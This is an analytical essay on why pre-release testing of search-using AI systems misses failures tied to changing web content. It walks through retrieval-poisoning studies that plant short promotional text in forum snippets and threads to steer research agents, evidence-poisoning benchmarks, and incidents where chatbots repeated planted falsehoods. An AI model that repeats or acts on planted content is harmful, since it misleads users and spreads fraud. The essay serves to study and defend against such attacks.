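# Can pre-deployment testing catch AI failures that depend on the live information environment?

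## What a test before release holds fixed, and what changes afterwards

Pre-deployment testing means measuring an AI system before its developer releases it to users. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers all run such tests, and the results inform decisions about whether to release a system and with what safeguards. Most of these systems are built around a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text of its own. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

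For some years, testers could treat the model as nearly the whole system because it answered questions from its weights. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity now search the web, open pages, read files and call other programs as they answer. The outside content that a deployed system reads is its live information environment, and it keeps changing after testing ends. For example, someone may add a comment to a forum thread, or a shop may raise its prices. Some failures occur only when a particular model processes particular content, which may not have existed when the model was tested.

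### How outside content gets into an answer

A model with a web search tool first has to decide whether to search. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on the Claude models, Claude searches for recent events, current prices and scores, and facts about people or products that may have changed. It answers directly when a request involves established facts, mathematics or creative writing. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an optional search tool and asked it for the capitals of 249 countries and territories. It ran no searches and got every one right. When they asked for the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death, in the month he died, it answered that he was alive.

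When a model does search, it seldom uses the user's exact words. For a question about lawn weeds, Google's example queries are "best herbicides for lawns", "remove weeds without chemicals" and "how to prevent weeds in lawn". OpenAI explains that ChatGPT likewise rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries, which it sometimes sends to outside search providers. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) put 651 questions about American home internet to the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini thirteen times and logged the searches. ChatGPT's model split a question into about four queries. It added the current year to 23% of the queries and a brand the user had not named to 28%. It also wrote new queries each time, so those from two runs on the same day overlapped by only 2.7%.

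The search engine then returns its results. Retrieval means fetching outside text and adding it to the model's input before the model answers. The text may be a full page or just a snippet, the two dozen or so words that accompany a link on a results page. A tool is any program that the model can call and whose result is added to its input. Web search is one, and OpenAI also supplies live feeds of sports, weather and financial data. An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, choosing searches and other tool calls as it goes. Anthropic estimates that a question about a single fact takes one to three searches and a comparison of several things takes ten or more.

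| Step | In the lawn example | Outside content that enters |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks | "How do I fix a lawn full of weeds?" | Any file or message the user attaches |
| The model writes queries | "best herbicides for lawns" | None in the first round; later, names found in earlier results |
| The search engine returns results | Ten links with snippets | The snippets, in the engine's order |
| The model opens a page | A gardening forum thread | Everything on the page, comments included |
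| The model calls another tool | A local weather forecast | Whatever the tool returns |
| The model answers | Advice with a few links | Nothing new |

Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT often runs further searches for companies it came across in its first round of searches, so text on one page can influence the model's later queries and which pages it reads next.

Users see little of this. In the same study, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three, so someone who checks the links is checking a small part of what the model consulted. All 22,315 pages it cited were among those its own searches had returned. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* warns users that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

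### The model stays the same and the content does not

Developers normally train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) draws the usual conclusion that an evaluation "remains valid until the next discrete update", because users get the same model that the evaluators tested. The paper's concern is future models whose weights would change during use. It treats retrieval as a milder problem because a retrieved document changes the model's input but not its weights, and someone can delete the document if it is harmful.

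All of that is right about the weights. But an answer depends on more than the weights. Write it as

answer = f(w, q, c),

where w stands for the weights, q for the user's question and c for the outside content that reaches the model. A test before release measures f with the content of the test date. Users in the following months get the same f and the same w with different content. The test result carries over to them only so far as the new content resembles the old in the respects that matter for the failure in question.

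Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises evaluators to test the whole product, with its filters and tools, and to reproduce tool outputs faithfully in the test environment. Even a faithful reproduction reflects those outputs as of a particular date. The paper also recommends monitoring after release, since behaviour may shift as external environments change.

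Testers often deliberately run a system against a snapshot, which is a saved copy of outside content fixed at one date. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a test for research agents, replaced live web search with a fixed, curated collection of documents because live search changes in ways that outsiders cannot see, which makes comparisons between systems unfair. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) offers a search service over saved crawls of the web, one of which contains pages collected between 2013 and 2024. Testing on the live web avoids stale pages on the day of the test, but the result still reflects the web as it was that day. OpenAI also lets developers switch between live and cached pages, so a developer could test a product in one mode and run it in the other.

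Published figures suggest that a snapshot ages quickly. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) followed AI search answers for about six weeks and compared the sources cited on consecutive days. Of all the sources cited on either day, an average of 34% to 42% appeared on both. Kirsten and colleagues ran the same queries two months apart. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had 18% of web pages in common between the two runs, compared with 45% for Google's ordinary results.

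These numbers overstate how much the web changed, because the systems' answers vary even when nothing outside them has changed. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) collected 60,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over four days in July 2026, asking each question fifty times in quick succession. Two answers to the same question put a different item first 32% of the time, regardless of how much time had passed between them. Kirsten and colleagues found a similar pattern in questions that call for yes, no or neither, where the answer changed in up to 27% of cases after five minutes and up to 28% after a day. A tester can measure this kind of variation before release by repeating the same question.

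Chen and Koudas come closer to isolating the slow change. They divided 90 days of answers into two-week windows and measured how much of the variation in citation counts among pages of the same website was repeatable. Within a window, 63–67% was. For ChatGPT, citation counts in one window shared 40% of their variation with counts in the next, and 14% with counts ten weeks later. Over ten weeks, the shared variation fell to 29% for Gemini and to zero for Perplexity. The measurements do not separate edits to pages from changes in how the engines rank them, but both have much the same effect on a tester using an old snapshot.

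Some subjects change less. *Still Fresh?* (2026) rechecked 203 technical questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building software on language models, against an October 2025 copy of the documentation. All but one still had supporting documents, although some of the material had moved to the documentation of competing toolkits, and the ranking of the search methods under test hardly changed. According to the paper, results may differ for other collections, including Wikipedia.

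### Why the content changes

Much outside content changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Sports seasons end, companies change their terms, and people die. This is awkward for testers because systems search most readily on these subjects. The subjects Anthropic lists as triggering a search are also, roughly, those where a snapshot goes out of date soonest. Testers can foresee the general kind of change, such as another election, and prepare for it to that extent.

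People also alter content because AI systems read it. The generative engine optimization industry advises publishers on how to get their pages into generated answers, and research contributes to that advice. Chen and Koudas found that pages whose titles and paragraphs match the questions people ask earn more citations, and they recommend writing pages that way. Google warns in its guide that producing pages for every variation of a search, mainly to manipulate rankings or AI responses, breaks its spam policy. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied a hostile version, in which someone adds a line of promotion to a forum thread that research agents often retrieve. After an early draft became public, moderators of a forum on medical supplements recognised that people were already trying this on their forum, and changed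 how they moderated. A widely used product will probably attract more of this content than an obscure one, and most of it will probably appear after release, when people can see which pages the product favours. A snapshot from before release therefore contains neither the manipulation nor the moderators' response to it.

The content that AI systems search also comes to include their own outputs. Someone publishes an article that a model wrote, or an agent posts on a forum or edits an encyclopedia, and a later search returns the text. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change what it or another system later reads. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and ran the cited pages through Pangram, a detector of AI-written text. Pangram classified about 16%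 of the distinct sources as AI-generated. That figure depends on the detector's accuracy and doesn't identify which model wrote each page, so it is evidence that these systems cite a fair amount of AI-written text, but not that any of them reads its own output. A model's effect on what it later reads is hard to test before release, because the model has published almost nothing by then and a snapshot taken at that point contains almost no trace of what it will write.

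### Exposure and the conditional failure rate

Zhang and colleagues use a piece of elementary probability that separates the model's part in a failure from the content's part. Exposure, E, is the event that the harmful or false content reaches the model's input. The conditional failure rate is the probability of a failure, F, once exposure has happened. In general,

Pr[F] = Pr[E] × Pr[F | E] + Pr[not E] × Pr[F | not E].

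If the failure never occurs without exposure, the second product is zero and what remains is

Pr[F] = Pr[E] × Pr[F | E].

In their experiments the failure was a report that mentioned a product or business the researchers had made up, and they saw no such mention without exposure, as one would expect with an invented name. Other failures can occur without exposure. The model that made the mistake about Ricky Hatton had retrieved nothing. Chen and Koudas found that for 46% of ChatGPT's mentions of brands the user had not named, no cited page named the brand. A tester who counted mentions of a real company would therefore also have to estimate the second product, for instance by running the same questions on content known to be clean.

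In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a tester asks a system 10,000 lawn-care questions, using a snapshot of gardening pages. In ten cases the system retrieves a forum comment recommending a weedkiller that ruins the soil, and in four of those it repeats the recommendation. Three months after release, the weedkiller's seller has pasted the comment into dozens of popular threads. The model has not changed, and it responds to the comment just as it did before.

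| Invented numbers | In the test | Three months after release |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.1% | 5% |
| Conditional failure rate | 40% | 40% |
| Failure rate (the product of the two) | 0.04% | 2% |
| Failures per million questions | 400 | 20,000 |

The test result was correct. On that content the system failed four times in 10,000 questions, and repeating the test would give about the same result. The forecast of 400 failures per million questions was wrong by a factor of fifty because it was based on the snapshot's exposure, which had changed by the month in question. A bigger test would not have helped, because a million questions on the same snapshot would only have given a more precise estimate of the 0.04% failure rate.

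Inserting the comment by hand would have helped somewhat, by giving a more precise estimate of the conditional failure rate, which is the share of exposures that lead to failure. Four failures in ten exposures are compatible with a conditional rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. If the tester instead inserts the comment into the retrieved text for 1,000 questions and counts 400 failures, the range narrows to roughly 37% to 43%. Anyone who later learns how often the comment is retrieved in deployment can multiply that frequency by the conditional rate to estimate how often it causes failures. The test itself gives no information about exposure, because the tester controls it. The plain test does measure exposure in the snapshot, but if the snapshot had not contained the comment, that test would have recorded no failures whether the conditional rate was zero or 100%.

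It therefore matters which of the two factors a method can measure before release, whether it uses an altered copy of the web, the live web, or deployment simulation (replaying past user conversations with a new model to forecast its behaviour).

The 40% held steady in the example because the example stipulated it. In practice the conditional rate is an average over the forms that the content takes,

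Pr[F | E] = Σ Pr[form k | E] × Pr[F | E, form k],

and it moves when the mix of forms moves. Length is one such feature. Zhang and colleagues measured conditional rates of 38–51% for a short text planted on a single page, but for one agent on one topic the rate went from 15% with eight planted words to 100% with about twenty-one. Position is another: when Chen and Koudas showed the small model behind their ChatGPT answers the same eight sources in different orders, it cited a given source 60% of the time in first place and 43% in last. Names count as well. An identical product description reached that model's top three in 80% of answers under one brand name and 39% under another, even though the prompt stated that the names were random. Larger models may be steadier than this one.

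The conditional rate also depends on how a system handles pages. Zhang and colleagues count an exposure when the search returns the altered text to the agent, but some agents cut off long text before the model sees it. If a developer changes the cutoff, the rate will change even though the model and the comment stay the same.

In the invented lawn example, suppose the seller rewrites the comment in the sober tone of a university advice leaflet, the system repeats that version 80% of the time, and that version comes to make up half of all exposures. The conditional rate is then 60%, and the failure rate rises from 2% to 3%. The tester could have included the leaflet version if anyone had thought of it, but the seller found it by trying out wordings on the released product.

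## Planted content in pages that AI search retrieves

Retrieval poisoning means planting or editing content so that an AI system will retrieve it and then repeat it or act on it. The content does not have to include instructions. A false recommendation written as an ordinary opinion can be enough if the model treats it as evidence.

Researchers first studied planted content in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system retrieves from a stored collection of documents. In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) summarise the two requirements of PoisonedRAG, an early attack: the system has to retrieve the planted text for the attacker's chosen question, and the model has to give the attacker's answer after reading it. A few planted texts were often enough. But the attacker had to be able to write to the collection, which Zhang and colleagues point out is often unrealistic when a company curates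 its own documents.

### Getting a planted text retrieved

Anyone can publish a page on the open web, but getting a search engine to return it is hard, and companies pay the search optimization industry more than $80 billion a year for help with this. Agents make it harder because they write their own queries, which an outsider cannot predict.

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech examined how adding text to a page that agents already retrieve could get around both obstacles. The method's success depends on how often agents retrieve the same pages, so the team put 176 questions in 11 topic clusters to three openly available research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The topics included cancelling a Comcast contract, antivirus software, brunch and cryptocurrency. All three agents used Google results and wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

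Eight platforms of user-written content, chiefly Reddit, supplied 17–23% of the pages the agents retrieved. In at least 10 of the 11 clusters of questions, each agent retrieved the same user-written page for two or more differently worded questions. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a cluster comparing products. Repetition varied widely by topic. STORM found 48 recurring pages about cancelling Comcast and only one about weight-loss supplements. Co-STORM and STORM shared 37 recurring pages, so a single edit to one of those pages could reach both agents.

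The team chose topics where people value community advice and where manipulation could be profitable, so these shares don't represent web searches in general. The shares also differ between commercial products. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research's. These figures exclude pages that the products read but didn't cite.

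### From the search results to the report

For each agent and cluster, the researchers picked the user-written page that the agent retrieved most often. They added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to that page's search snippet. They edited the search results before the agent received them, so nothing changed on the web itself. They also tried this with the three most often retrieved pages, and with every page in the most often retrieved forum.

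| Agent | Where the text was | Exposure | Mention, given exposure | Mention, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | One page | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Co-STORM | Three pages | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| Co-STORM | Whole forum | 66.7% | 61.0% | 40.7% |
| STORM | One page | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| STORM | Three pages | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| STORM | Whole forum | 90.3% | 56.9% | 51.4% |
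| OmniThink | One page | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| OmniThink | Three pages | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
| OmniThink | Whole forum | 86.4% | 23.1% | 20.0% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. For Co-STORM with one altered page,

0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307.

About four runs in ten were safe because the search never returned the altered snippet. In roughly half of the others, the agent received the snippet but left the product out of its report. The 38–51% that Zhang and colleagues give for a single page is the mention rate among runs where the agent received the snippet, though their abstract reads as if it covered all reports. Across all runs, the rate was 22–37%.

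The agents use retrieved snippets differently. Co-STORM adds every snippet to the notes it writes from, and it cited the altered page in every exposed run. STORM simulates conversations between several experts, some of whom ignore the planted text. OmniThink splits the retrieved material into chunks and keeps only the three chunks that best match each section of the report, which removes some of the planted text before the model writes.

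Multiplying exposure by the conditional rate can overestimate failures, as OmniThink's last row shows. Altering a whole forum raised exposure from 57% to 86%, but mentions fell slightly, from 21.7% to 20.0% of runs. A tester who had measured the conditional rate on one page and multiplied it by the higher exposure would have forecast about 33%.

The topic also mattered. When exposed to an invented roadside assistance service, Co-STORM mentioned it in 67% of runs and STORM in all of them. For an invented cryptocurrency, the figures were 30% and zero. Zhang and colleagues speculate that the model is more cautious about an unknown coin than an unknown towing company. The individual percentages are rough because each cluster had only 16 questions on average.

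Snippets are short, so 13 extra words make up a large part of one. The team therefore also gave the agents whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with a planted passage of some 130 words at the end. The planted text made up 0.5–3.9% of everything retrieved. Altering three threads had less effect than altering three snippets, but it still led to a mention in 53% of exposed runs for Co-STORM, 41% for STORM and 30% for OmniThink, compared with 62%, 52% and 42% for snippets.

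In the original clusters on supplements, the agents were almost never exposed to planted content. After moderators of supplement forums reported real manipulation, the researchers adapted 460 questions from posts on those forums and ran them through Co-STORM, with a nonexistent compound as the planted recommendation. The compound reached the agent in 99 runs and appeared in 46 reports, 10% of the total. Those 46 reports were 46.5% of the runs with exposure, close to the 50.6% in the main experiment, although exposure was only about a third as high. For this one agent, then, the rate given exposure carried over to the new questions much better than the exposure rate did. The near-zero result for supplements in the first experiment depended on the choice of questions.

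All of these runs used one small model. The researchers could not intercept the searches of OpenAI's or Google's research products, and considered it unethical to test them by planting text on the real web. They also did not measure how long a planted comment survives moderation, or whether the pages they targeted keep their place in search results.

### Models that abstain and models that repeat

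The choice of model can matter more than the choice of attack. Cui and Liu ran five poisoning methods, two of them versions of PoisonedRAG, against six models that answered from fixed document collections. They sorted the answers by whether the model said it did not know, repeated a planted claim, or gave some other answer that they could not trace to the planted text.

On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, Google's Gemma models and Meta's Llama 3 repeated the planted claim in 72–95% of cases, depending on the method. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini repeated it in 48–57% of cases and abstained in most of the rest. Across two question sets, OpenAI's later GPT-5-mini repeated the planted claim in 3–10% of cases and abstained in 88–97%.

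A tester who counted only false answers would rank GPT-5-mini far ahead. However, Cui and Liu do not report testing the same questions on clean documents, so the figures do not show how much of the abstention was due to the poisoning. A model that abstained just as often on clean documents would be safe but nearly useless. Their main purpose was to build a tool that logs the text given to the model. After a bad answer, the tool blanks out parts of that text and reruns the model to find the passage responsible. This can help an operator clean up a document collection after a failure has been discovered.

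### False claims with apparent support

A careful agent might discount a false claim in a single forum comment, but a claim that several pages seem to confirm is harder to dismiss. In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called the Apollo-9 and filled web pages with fake reviews, rankings and testimonials for it. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as the motive for HAE-GEO, a benchmark that measures how agents cope as a false claim gains apparent support.

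The dataset combines 72,039 real web pages about products in eight categories with 770 planted pages promoting invented brands. The planted pages come in three versions. The first is a personal or community post that simply asserts a claim about the brand. The second puts the same claim in a buying guide, ranking or review, and the third surrounds it with what look like ratings, certifications and test reports. The brand, the claim and the number of planted pages stay the same across the versions, so differences in the results come from the presentation.

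Ten agents, each built on a different model, then answered 120 shopping questions with each version. An agent could search and open pages for up to ten rounds. Searches returned only titles and addresses. Every agent ran once with a standard prompt and once with a prompt that urged caution about manipulated content. The table gives the share of exposed runs in which the final answer endorsed an invented brand, even weakly.

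| Agent | Prompt | Plain claim | In a guide or review | With apparent support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | Standard | 43% | 48% | 51% |
| Average of all ten | Warning | 29% | 36% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 30% | 39% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Warning | 17% | 20% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 33% | 48% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Warning | 33% | 49% | 43% |
| Kimi K3 | Standard | 38% | 32% | 36% |
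| Kimi K3 | Warning | 11% | 24% | 19% |

On average the agents did worse as the claim gained support, but not all of them did. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, endorsed the invented brands about equally often at all three levels under the standard prompt. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 60 exposed questions per agent at each level, so a gap of a few percentage points is weak evidence of a real difference.

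The agents' assessment of the evidence worsened more clearly than their final answers did. Bi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.5, score from 0 to 2 whether an agent recognised that the planted material was unverifiable or falsely presented as independent. Under the standard prompt, the average score fell from 1.02 for the plain claim to 0.33 for the version with apparent support. A test that used only crude planted text would therefore have made most of these agents look better than they were.

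### Why extra checking seldom led to recovery

Bi and colleagues compared full agents, which can keep searching, with versions of the same two models that received one batch of pages and had to answer immediately. The full agents endorsed invented brands less often, including on questions where both versions had seen the planted pages, but they were not much better at recognising what was wrong with the evidence. Letting the two models reason before answering also lowered endorsement by 9 to 20 percentage points.

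The warning prompt was meant to make agents check claims. Bi and colleagues counted a check only if the agent searched specifically for independent information about the brand and then opened a new page that was not planted. Agents did this in about 2% of exposed runs under the standard prompt and 17% under the warning. With the warning, the rate stayed at 17% across all three levels of apparent support for the claim, but as support increased, endorsements rose from 29% to 39% and checks changed the agents' conclusions less often.

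Most of the extra checking also came from agents that had not visibly taken up the false brand. Across all ten agents and all three levels, there were only 23 warned runs in which an agent first treated the brand as a candidate and later obtained independent evidence. In 17 of those, it dropped the brand. Bi and colleagues conclude that checking rarely leads to recovery, which is true as a share of all runs. But their figures suggest that recovery is rare mainly because agents seldom go back to check a claim they have already accepted. Twenty-three runs are too few to say how reliably agents recover once they do check.

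The strict definition probably misses some corrections as well. The GPT-5.5 grader used its own judgment of each run to score recovery from 0 to 2. Kimi K3 averaged 1.89 over 54 warned runs, and GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller model, averaged 0.19 over 42. Some agents evidently drop a brand without running the sequence of searches that counts as a check. GPT-5.6 Sol's logs contained only tool calls and final answers, so nobody could tell whether it did this.

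The warning added 1.8 tool calls per question and about a quarter more text processing. It also made all ten agents' answers less useful, by 0.01 to 0.27 points on the two-point scale.

### Filters and what they cost

The simplest defence against planted comments is to block sites where anyone can comment. Zhang and colleagues blocked the eight platforms for Co-STORM and reran all 176 questions. This rules out attacks through those platforms, but it also reduced the average number of pages per question from 12.5 to 10.2. A grading model's score for the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and the sources became slightly less varied.

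The researchers say that blocking sites degrades the reports, although they measured a loss of only about 1%. They argue that the scores mainly reflect how well the model writes up whatever material it has, and would barely drop if first-hand accounts were missing. This is plausible, since someone who asks how other customers got out of a contract wants the forum thread, but a fluent summary of the company's help page could still earn a high score. No one has measured how much blocking hurts users, and a blocklist doesn't stop planted content on sites it leaves out.

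The team also tested filters that inspect each snippet. Some older attacks produced garbled text, which can be detected because it is hard for a language model to predict. On 300 planted and 300 genuine snippets, three detectors based on predictability scored between 0.62 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The planted snippets were more predictable than the genuine ones, so a filter that discards odd-looking text would remove real people's posts and keep the advertisements. Using a language model to check each user-written snippet would increase the number of model calls by 7–11%, and checking every snippet would increase it by 33–61%. Zhang and colleagues estimated these increases but did not measure how many planted snippets the checks would catch.

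Inspecting the finished report did no better. Reports with a planted mention were more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on different questions in the cluster were to each other. This comparison may make the attack look harder to detect than it is, because two answers to the same question should be similar anyway. A fairer test would compare the altered report with two clean runs of the same question. Still, one added recommendation changes little in a 500-word report, and an operator would not normally have a clean copy for comparison.

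### Cases outside the laboratory

Moderators have seen attempts at this kind of manipulation for some time. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes how r/biohackers, a Reddit forum on supplements and self-experimentation, banned discussion of peptides because sellers were flooding it with inauthentic posts. One of its moderators described a thread in which an apparent patient asked about cholesterol, drew comments and then added a link to an app. The moderator believed the app's makers had written the post and used bots for some of the comments. Zhang and colleagues connect changes in moderation to the publicity around their draft, but 404 Media had reported the r/biohackers ban a week before it covered the draft. These accounts are good evidence that people try to plant text, but they don't show how often a commercial AI product repeated it.

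In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated a planted story that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Its Search Assist feature scans the web and writes a brief answer citing one or two sources. Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit group founded that January to feed absurd falsehoods to AI systems, had been posting that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) quotes one post in which Trump also died of the disease, on June 7, after a bite from Vance that was supposed to give him superpowers. A website called WKNA49 then ran the story as news, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*.

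When asked, Search Assist said that Trump had died of rabies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) identifies the answer's sources as the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo corrected the answer and said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature. Reddit took no action against the group, telling AdNews that the posts were clearly satire.

Blocking user-written sites would not have stopped DuckDuckGo's Search Assist from wrongly claiming that Trump had died. The joke began on Reddit, but the page that Search Assist cited was on an ordinary website, which the Cornell team's blocklist would have allowed. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that DuckDuckGo's AI tools run on models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. A model's developer cannot test it before release with every search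 system that customers will later attach.

Vandalism of a single page can have the same result. In August 2026, Google's search results falsely reported the death of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, after someone maliciously edited his Wikipedia article, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO* (2026). False content can also reach an answer when nobody planted it for an AI system. Fortune (2024) identified an eleven-year-old Reddit joke as the likely source of Google's advice to put glue on pizza.

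The largest count so far covers online shopping and comes from a company, Podqi, not from independent researchers. Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. It checked 6,795 answers (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*). *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) gives the results. Risky sites, which impersonated real shops, revived defunct ones or sold knockoffs, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it, 34% passed it on without comment and 9% warned against it. Results were worst for small brands, and questions about regional websites were among the riskiest.

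The 57% is a share of the sites that appeared in answers, not of the times a chatbot encountered a fake shop. If a chatbot retrieved a fake shop and left it out of its answer, Podqi did not count it, so the failure rate per exposure could be well below 57%. The study also doesn't establish whether the sites were made to fool AI systems or to defraud anyone who found them. The scam-checking service Ask Silver found cloned versions of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm, in ChatGPT's shopping results, and TechSpot reports that such clones take orders, deliver nothing and steal payment details. These shops make money from anyone who finds them, through a chatbot or an ordinary search. By contrast, a BBC journalist who got ChatGPT to call him a hot-dog eating champion had invented the title to fool AI systems. Landymore mentions both kinds of deception, and a chatbot reading the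 pages has no direct way to tell them apart.

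## False claims about events that happen after release

When a war starts, people post guesses, made-up stories and old videos with new captions within minutes, and reporters need hours or days to check them. An AI system that searches before they finish may find mostly false accounts, even if nobody planted them to mislead it. Testers cannot include these claims in a pre-release test, because nobody has made them yet.

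During the Israel-Iran war of June 2025, social media users claimed that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes secretly flying to Iran. Both the tracking service and the airline denied this. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, asked eleven chatbots about the claim six days after it first appeared, and six of them repeated it as fact. Both authors work for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and sells data on false stories to AI developers. Britain's *Telegraph* and Australia's News.com.au had also carried the story, so a system that read only established news outlets would still have found support for it.

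### When few reliable pages exist

Chatbots can do well on the day's news if a reliable report is already online. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports a test of six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions that researchers wrote from same-day BBC stories. The best system got 96% right. In over 70% of the wrong answers, the system had either found no relevant page or answered from a different page on the same theme. Systems that retrieved a correct source almost always gave the correct answer. When the researchers added a false detail to some of the questions, accuracy among four leading systems fell from 88–96% to 19–70%.

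A BBC article covered each of those questions, but a new falsehood can create a data void, which is a query for which few reliable pages exist. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a missile strike had killed a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen. No such instructor existed, and online the name had previously referred to an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America, so the pages about a pilot of that name were the ones spreading the claim. Sadeghi, who edits NewsGuard's coverage of foreign influence, reports in *AI and Data Voids* (2025) that several chatbots repeated the story. The cargo plane claim was a different problem, because plenty of pages from normally reliable outlets covered it and were wrong.

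In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) invented 56 harmless false claims on subjects with almost no coverage and published one web page for each. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claims 25 days later. The page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers. The rate was 56% for pages on a long-established website and zero for pages on the least visible sites. Only 27% of the answers that used a page's content included any warning about it.

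Of the five kinds of claim tested, those attached to a recent event were the most likely to appear, with odds about three and a half times the average. The events were trade shows and conferences, so the results may differ for real crises, when thousands of people are writing at once. After accounting for factors such as the site, the chatbot and the wording of the question, unexplained differences between voids made up 37% of the remaining variation. A tester who tried a handful of invented claims would therefore learn only roughly how a system would handle the next one.

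The shortage of reliable information about a new false claim usually eases as corrections appear. Since February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact has asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about false claims just before publishing each fact check, and again afterwards. Full Fact (2026) lists 39 major errors from the first five months, of which 33 occurred before publication and six after. Every system that had accepted a fake photograph of a Ryanair cabin window corrected its answer once the fact check was online. But two Gemini models still said that an AI-generated picture of Earth was a real photograph from the Artemis II mission. Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly stated that he was not the mayor.

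This is close to an ideal experiment, because the chatbots answered the same question before and after the outside content changed. Some of the changes in their answers may still be due to chance, since answers vary between runs, and the list doesn't include how many questions the chatbots got right. OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used developer interfaces, which differ from the products most people use. Google added that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retried them. But Google retried them after Full Fact got in touch, when the fact checks were already available, so the retest is weak evidence of what the website would have answered on the first day.

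### What changed when chatbots began to search

Chatbots used to avoid many of these errors by declining to answer. In August 2024, ten leading chatbots gave no answer to 31% of NewsGuard's questions about false claims in the news and repeated the claim 18% of the time. A year later, they answered every question and repeated the claim 35% of the time (NewsGuard, *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, 2025). NewsGuard calls this a structural trade-off because chatbots with live search no longer refuse or cite a cutoff date, but they treat unreliable pages as credible.

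Chatbots also debunked false claims more often. The press release for the same audit, from NewsGuard (2025), combines refusals with repeated false claims. This total fell from 49% to 35%, which means that debunks rose from 51% to 65%. Refusals fell by 31 percentage points, while repeated false claims rose by 17 points and debunks by 14. Among the questions that chatbots answered, the share with a false claim rose from 26% to 35%, a smaller increase than the near-doubling in the headline figure. Whether users were better off depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

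NewsGuard has published comparable figures for other months, among them NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) for July 2025.

| Audit | Chatbots | Repeated the claim | No answer | Debunked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 10 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 11 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 11 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Live search cannot explain all of the rise between the two Augusts. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that developers had also changed the chatbots to decline fewer prompts, and the audit measures the combined effect of both changes. The models were also newer. Perplexity was already a search product in 2024, yet according to The Decoder it went from debunking every claim to repeating almost half of them.

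NewsGuard also picks new claims for each audit, and the rate jumped from 20% to 35% between July and August 2025, nearly as large a rise as over the whole year. Each audit uses only ten claims. According to Euronews (2025), analysts put each claim to a chatbot in a neutral prompt, a leading prompt that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt written to get around safeguards. That makes thirty answers per chatbot, so Claude's 10% in August 2025 was three answers and Gemini's 17% was five. Isolating the effect of search would require testing the same model on the same claims on the same day, with search on and off and the same instructions about when to refuse.

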